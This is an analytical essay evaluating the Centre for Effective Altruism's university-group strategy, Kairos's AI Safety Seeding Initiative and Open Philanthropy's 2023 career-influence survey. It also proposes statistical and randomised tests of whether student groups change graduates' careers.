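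This comparison is crude because some highly engaged members may have taken the course in an earlier year, and organizers in different places may use the label differently. Pijpers's argument was about how much influence students would have after they graduated, so the comparison doesn't refute it. But it means the case for the pilot depends heavily on those later careers, which CEA can't yet measure for anyone who joined in 2024.

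In *Building sustainable momentum*, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) listed the revival of several pilot groups, including Stanford's, among the achievements of 2025. Stanford's 2020 group had been one of the two models for the pilot, yet it needed reviving within about five years. The group had also faded in 2016, and CEA had used that decline to argue for full-time staff. Stanford had full-time organizers in early 2022, and its group later received money from Open Philanthropy, but this evidently didn't prevent another decline. The group might have lasted if CEA had kept the Campus Specialist program going. But a strategy that relies on a few excellent groups has to keep rebuilding them, and any estimate of the groups' value should include the cost of doing so.

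CEA's chief executive also said that CEA had prioritized the pilot for its density of talent, even though it added few people to the headline figures. By early 2026 the pilot had its own team, according to *Program Manager, Global Groups*, a CEA job advertisement for someone to run its support for all the other groups. That support reached 223 organizers in 50 countries in 2025, but CEA said it wasn't clear that groups were reaching their potential and that it hadn't yet perfected a way of helping volunteers on a large scale. The general program was evidently less settled than Pijpers had thought when he cited it as a reason to feel better about the pilot.

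### Thirty-six universities without an AI safety group

In July 2026 Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog, who had both founded student AI safety groups, launched the AI Safety Seeding Initiative with funding from Kairos. They reported in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) that only 37 of the top 100 American universities had an AI safety group. About 200,000 students attended top-30 universities without one.

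Chin and Rodskog thought a new group depended on an unusual student, one who had learned about AI safety without a local group, found out that Kairos offered money and mentors, and was willing to start a club alone. Founding a group takes a lot of time, and the founder has to speak in public and become known on campus as the AI safety person. Chin and Rodskog were betting that many capable students hadn't founded groups because these demands put them off, they didn't know about the help, or they had never considered it.

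Their plan for finding these students has four steps:

1. They search LinkedIn, social media and online AI safety communities, and ask others for referrals. They told people to refer students even if the chance of success was low.
2. They hold a 20-minute call to judge a student's motives, knowledge of AI safety, initiative and free time.
3. They help the student find co-founders, build a website, plan the group's first months and apply to Kairos's Pathfinder program.
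4. For especially promising groups, they may continue to advise through the autumn, or do some of the organizing themselves or through volunteers from other groups.

This resembles CEA's search for leaders at Georgetown before the Campus Specialist program, except that Kairos is paying a team to do it at dozens of universities.

The list of 36 is much more varied than CEA's lists. It starts with Duke and the University of Pennsylvania and includes ten public universities, such as Ohio State, Texas A&M and Michigan State. It also includes ten small colleges, such as Pomona and Williams, and two historically Black institutions, Howard and Spelman. Only Penn and Swarthmore had been on CEA's list of 17. Penn is on all three lists because it had an effective altruism group that CEA wanted to strengthen but no AI safety group.

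Chin and Rodskog looked for universities that lacked a group, whereas CEA looked for those whose students were most likely to become influential. Harvard would therefore be near the top of CEA's list however many organizers it already had, but Chin and Rodskog left off Harvard and MIT, which have two of the strongest AI safety groups. A university should also drop off their list as soon as someone starts a group there, while CEA's test gives no particular reason to remove a university that is doing well. If the first organizer at a university achieves more than the fifth, which seems likely, then focusing on universities without a group is a good way to spend a small budget.

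Prestige still mattered, because Chin and Rodskog started from the top 100 universities and counted the students at the top 30. They compiled the list by hand, and it leaves out at least 27 of the 63 top universities without a group. But they were open to leads from anywhere. When Chris Leong asked whether the project was only for the United States, Chin replied that they had focused there at first because they had limited capacity and knew American universities, but that they would likely expand.

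Their evidence supports the claim that groups are useful better than the claim that these groups will be. They cited a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on respondents' careers. CEA had used a similar finding from an Open Philanthropy survey to advertise the Strategy Lead job. The 2023 survey has the same limits as the 2020 survey, because it leaves out people who never got involved. Their examples of successful AI safety groups were at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley, where groups had advantages that a founder at Wake Forest or Grinnell won't have, such as many researchers nearby.

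Founders whom someone else had to find and persuade may also be less likely to keep going, though the call is meant to screen for initiative. If the new groups survive, they could allow a comparison CEA never made, between capable organizers at the most selective universities and those elsewhere. Kairos would need to track both for several years, including the groups that fail.

Kairos still uses prestige to pick universities. It described its plans for 2026 as starting more groups "at top universities", and said it assumes "heavy-tailed returns to talent". CEA's list rested on the same belief, that a few people account for most of the value. But Kairos applies it mainly to people from any university who have already joined its programs, and gives the most promising more attention. This seems fairer than choosing the campus first, and should find talented students whom a short list would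 miss. The Seeding Initiative is a useful addition because Kairos can only find these students if they apply.

### Recruiters outside effective altruism groups

Other organizations choose campuses in a similar way. The School for Moral Ambition, a nonprofit that encourages people to move into work with more social value, has advertised on effective altruism's *Opportunities Board* for part-time campus recruiters in Cambridge (Massachusetts), Princeton, Stanford and Nashville. The first three are home to universities on CEA's 2021 list, and Nashville is home to Vanderbilt, which is on the Seeding Initiative's list.

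The recruiters were to build relationships with student societies, professors and careers offices, hold events, and track progress toward a target number of applications to the school's fellowships. They would earn $46 to $56 an hour, about twice what Open Philanthropy had paid American undergraduates to run groups. Students are unlikely to find this pay strange, because companies also pay people to recruit on campus. But a recruiter on these terms would find it harder to build a group in which students spend a year working out what they think.

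## What did the strategy achieve against its own targets?

CEA missed the targets it set for organizers and Campus Centres, and it never reported whether its groups sent as many people into important careers as it had hoped. Its current targets are due in 2027.

| Target (year set) | Due | What the figures show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The equivalent of 50 full-time local organizers (2018) | A few years later | 20 in 2020 | Missed |
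| Full-time organizers in most of about 15 major universities and cities (2018) | A few years later | More than half of CEA's priority locations had none in 2021 | Probably missed |
| Over 100 people a year entering high-priority jobs (2018) | A few years later | No annual count | Never reported |
| A dozen Campus Centres (2021) | 2024 | CEA closed the program in 2022 | Missed |
| Eight people a year from each centre starting careers on major problems (2021) | 2024 | A rough estimate in 2021 and no later count | Never reported |
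| Eight new highly engaged people a year at each pilot university (2024) | 2026–27 | About eight per group in 2025, if there were still ten groups | Not yet due |
| 50 students a year finishing the introductory course at each pilot university (2024) | 2026–27 | About 24 per group in 2025, if there were still ten groups | Not yet due |
| Ten groups at an exceptional level (2024) | June 2027 | CEA says several groups revived in 2025 | Not yet due |

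CEA called the 2018 figures one possible vision, so missing them isn't much of a failure. The target for Campus Centres was closer to a promise, because CEA thought a dozen centres were very plausible and recruited people on that basis. But it gave up the program within a year, so the missed target is little evidence of whether the centres would have worked.

CEA reported on staffing more readily than on careers, partly because it kept changing its measure of success, from interviews to "significant actions" to careers started. Each change was defensible, but as a result no single measure covers the whole period from the first grants to the Campus Specialists.

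The pilot groups appear to have reached CEA's target of eight highly engaged people a year early, but they may not have. The target was for *new* highly engaged people, while CEA's 2025 figures are for highly engaged members, who may include people from earlier years. CEA's goals also implied about 16 highly engaged people for every 100 who finished the course, and the pilot groups reported 36. Their courses may be working twice as well as CEA planned, but it seems more likely that organizers use the label loosely or count some people twice.

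### How much of the credit belongs to the groups?

CEA's 2021 estimate of 8 to 10 highly engaged people a year at top campuses included those who would have become highly engaged anyway, and CEA didn't explain how it counted them.

Two other CEA exercises suggest how much of that total was due to the groups. In its 2020 review, CEA judged that groups had made a moderate or strong difference to about a quarter of the members who had taken significant action (22 of 86). Its guess about the accelerator in autumn 2022 works out to between 23% and 45% of the highly engaged students organizers reported. If similar shares applied at the top campuses, each group there would have been responsible for about two to four people a year.

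At that rate, a dozen Campus Centres would have added 25 to 50 people a year, not the 100 CEA had in mind. This might still have been worth the money, given how much CEA valued a career. But the shares are CEA's own guesses and come from different groups, many of them new.

When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) closed the program, it claimed credit for at least ten new part-time organizers at top universities. If they worked about as many hours as the organizers on its 2021 grants, they would equal about three full-time people. Staff thought the focus universities could use 34 or more. CEA also said it had helped start groups at several focus universities and supported others through changes of leadership. That may have mattered more, but CEA didn't name the groups.

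### The 2023 survey

The strongest evidence for student groups in general comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) reports answers from 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies, people at technical, policy and field-building organizations, and promising people early in their careers.

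The survey asked them to name the four most important influences on their career path, without a list to choose from. They could name a partner or their own curiosity, for example, and Bergal's team sorted the answers into categories by hand. University groups came first, with 82 people (25%) naming one. 80,000 Hours followed with 66 (20%), then effective altruism conferences with 38 (12%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality with 37 (11%). In all, 60% named at least one program or organization that Open Philanthropy was funding.

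The ranking depends partly on the categories. Bergal's team counted university groups as one category but listed writers separately. Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander together received 101 mentions. If each mention had come from a different person, a combined "writing" category would have led with 31%. Some people probably named two writers, so the true share is lower, but the published table doesn't show whether it falls below 25%.

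The order is also different in surveys of the wider movement. *EA Survey 2022* found that respondents had most often first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact (22.6%), followed by 80,000 Hours (13.5%). Local and university groups had become a more common first source than before. This is some independent support for the groups, though hearing about a movement is very different from changing careers because of it.

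Bergal acknowledged that her team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organizations, so people whom those organizations had helped were more likely to be in the sample. She also noted that respondents knew the survey came from a funder of many of these programs. Her team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but she published the raw percentages.

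This survey is more useful than the 2020 one for judging paid organizing because it mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when CEA was paying organizers at its focus universities. Much of the influence in the earlier survey came from volunteers. But Bergal didn't break down the 82 answers by university or separate paid from unpaid groups, so the answers could have come mainly from Harvard and Oxford or from dozens of places that CEA never considered.

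She also published accounts from nine people whose work she thought valuable, and said she had cherry-picked them to some extent. Three had found the AI safety community at Harvard. One of them, Adam Kaufman, who now works at Redwood Research, thought that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. These accounts are good evidence that a campus group can matter a lot to an individual student.

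Two of the others complicate the case for a short list of universities. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, ranked his university effective altruism group as the most important influence on his career. He had helped run the group at the University of Queensland, which was on none of CEA's lists. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had sped her up by perhaps six months, though knowing them also led to a summer fellowship.

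The survey didn't ask respondents how different their plans would have been without their group. A student whose whole career depended on a group and a student whose career it sped up by six months could both name it among their top four influences. Six months is about one-eightieth of a 40-year career, though it would count for much more if the next few years matter most for AI, as many people in the field believe.

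When Open Philanthropy announced the end of undergraduate stipends in December 2024, it also referred to "more recent impact evaluation work." It said that this work and its older data suggested that organizing "really moves the needle" on graduates entering jobs with altruistic impact. The evaluation is hard to find. The 2023 survey may have been part of it, since Bergal says the survey was meant partly to assess her team's grants. If so, the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. A comparison of campuses with and without groups would be far more informative, but the announcement gives no sign of whether Open Philanthropy's staff made one.

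### Kairos's 80 placements

Kairos counted around 80 former participants with full-time AI safety jobs. It included only people working for employers that staff considered committed to AI safety or policy, which it called a relatively high bar. An online search would also have missed people with little public information about their work, so the count of jobs is probably too low.

It is much less clear how many of the 80 were due to Kairos. Kairos pointed out that it often meets people early, that many had been through no other AI safety program, and that it surveys participants before and after its programs. For those who had been through no other program, no other program could have been the cause. But a person who applied to a research program was already interested, and might have found a job through a supervisor or by applying for one.

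The figure of 80 also doesn't measure what student groups achieve. Kairos combined participants in its research program with the organizers it funds, and gave no separate figures. Its records presumably don't cover ordinary members of campus groups, so a student who joined the Georgia Tech group and then got a job would be counted only if they had also entered a Kairos program. The groups may therefore have placed many more people than were counted, or most of the 80 may have come through the research program without help from a group.

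Kairos's announcement sets a target for staff size but none for placements, whereas CEA published numbers that outsiders could hold it to.

### How could someone test it properly?

A test needs an estimate of what would have happened without a group, and an organization could begin with existing data. Kairos started its search from its own participants. A researcher could instead list everyone who works at a fixed set of organizations and record where and when each person studied. The list would include graduates who had never heard of a student group, and nobody would have to remember what had influenced them. For effective altruism groups, the list would also need employers in global health and animal welfare.

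The researcher could then compare graduating classes at the same university. Stanford is a good place to start, because its effective altruism group lapsed for a few years from 2016 and then recovered. If far fewer graduates from the lapsed years went into this work, CEA's guess that the movement lost several excellent people because of the lapse would be much more plausible.

The field was also growing over those years, so the researcher would need to compare Stanford with universities whose groups stayed active, such as Oxford and Cambridge. A harder problem is that a group may lapse *because* few students that year cared about its subject. Those students would have been less likely to enter the field with or without a group, so the comparison would overstate the group's effect. The fairest comparison would use lapses with an accidental cause, such as a sole leader leaving with no successor.

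One university wouldn't be enough. Suppose that *b* graduates in each class would enter the field without a group, and that a group adds *d* more. If these careers come about independently, the number of classes needed on each side of the comparison is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.8 × (2*b* + *d*) / *d*²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table uses this formula with some illustrative numbers.

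| Entering the field without a group, per class | Added by the group, per class | Classes needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 27 |
| 1 | 1 | 24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 79 |

Even if a group doubles the number from three to six, the test needs about eight classes with a group and eight without. Stanford's years without an active group would supply perhaps three of the second eight. The test would actually need more classes than this, because students often influence their friends' decisions, but a researcher could probably find enough cases where a group lapsed or started late among the universities that CEA and Open Philanthropy supported.

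Kairos could run a cleaner test with the new groups it is helping to start. Chin and Rodskog, who lead the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, have 36 priority universities and limited time. They could pair similar universities, such as Ohio State with Michigan State or Pomona with Williams, and randomly choose which of each pair to approach now and which in two years. If a student at a university in the later batch started a group unprompted, the researcher would still count that university in the later batch to keep the comparison fair.

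Eighteen pairs would supply 36 classes on each side in two years. That would be enough to detect the effect of a group that doubled the number of graduates entering the field from one a year to two, provided nearly every university approached ended up with a working group. If only half did, the average gain would halve and the test would need more than twice as many classes. Counting places in selective research fellowships instead of jobs would give earlier and probably larger numbers. Chin and Rodskog have been recruiting since July 2026, so the draw would now have to cover universities they haven't approached yet, including the top universities they left off the list.

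If groups work as well as their backers believe, delaying help to half the universities means some students miss out on the benefits. But two people can't start 36 groups at once, so some universities will have to wait anyway, and a lottery only changes which ones.

The easiest test would compare applicants who were narrowly rejected with those who were narrowly accepted. CEA could do this for its mentoring program, for which it turned down 46 of 175 group applications in 2024. This would measure the effect of mentoring rather than the effect of having a group, since a rejected group may carry on without help. Kairos could do the same for its research program, using its existing search method. Its planned shared database, Talent Commons, is meant to eventually help track the results of field-building programs, but people can opt out, and those who leave the field may be the most likely to.

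Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so an evaluation costing $500,000 would take only about a third of one percent of its annual giving. Time may be a better objection. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bergal's post guessed that about half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' own research ability, and wanted less effort spent on beginners. If that is right, a lottery with results in 2029 will come too late to be much use, but a study of past graduates could produce results within months.

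Whoever runs the test would also have to decide which jobs count as good outcomes. One of Bergal's nine people now works on alignment at OpenAI, but another commenter under her post thought it would be good if recent recruiting produced few new employees for the AI companies. Bergal acknowledged that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or empowering people who make things worse, and she named Bankman-Fried's actions as a substantial negative. Her best guess was that the good had far outweighed the harm, but a count of placements treats every hire as a gain and leaves out any harm.
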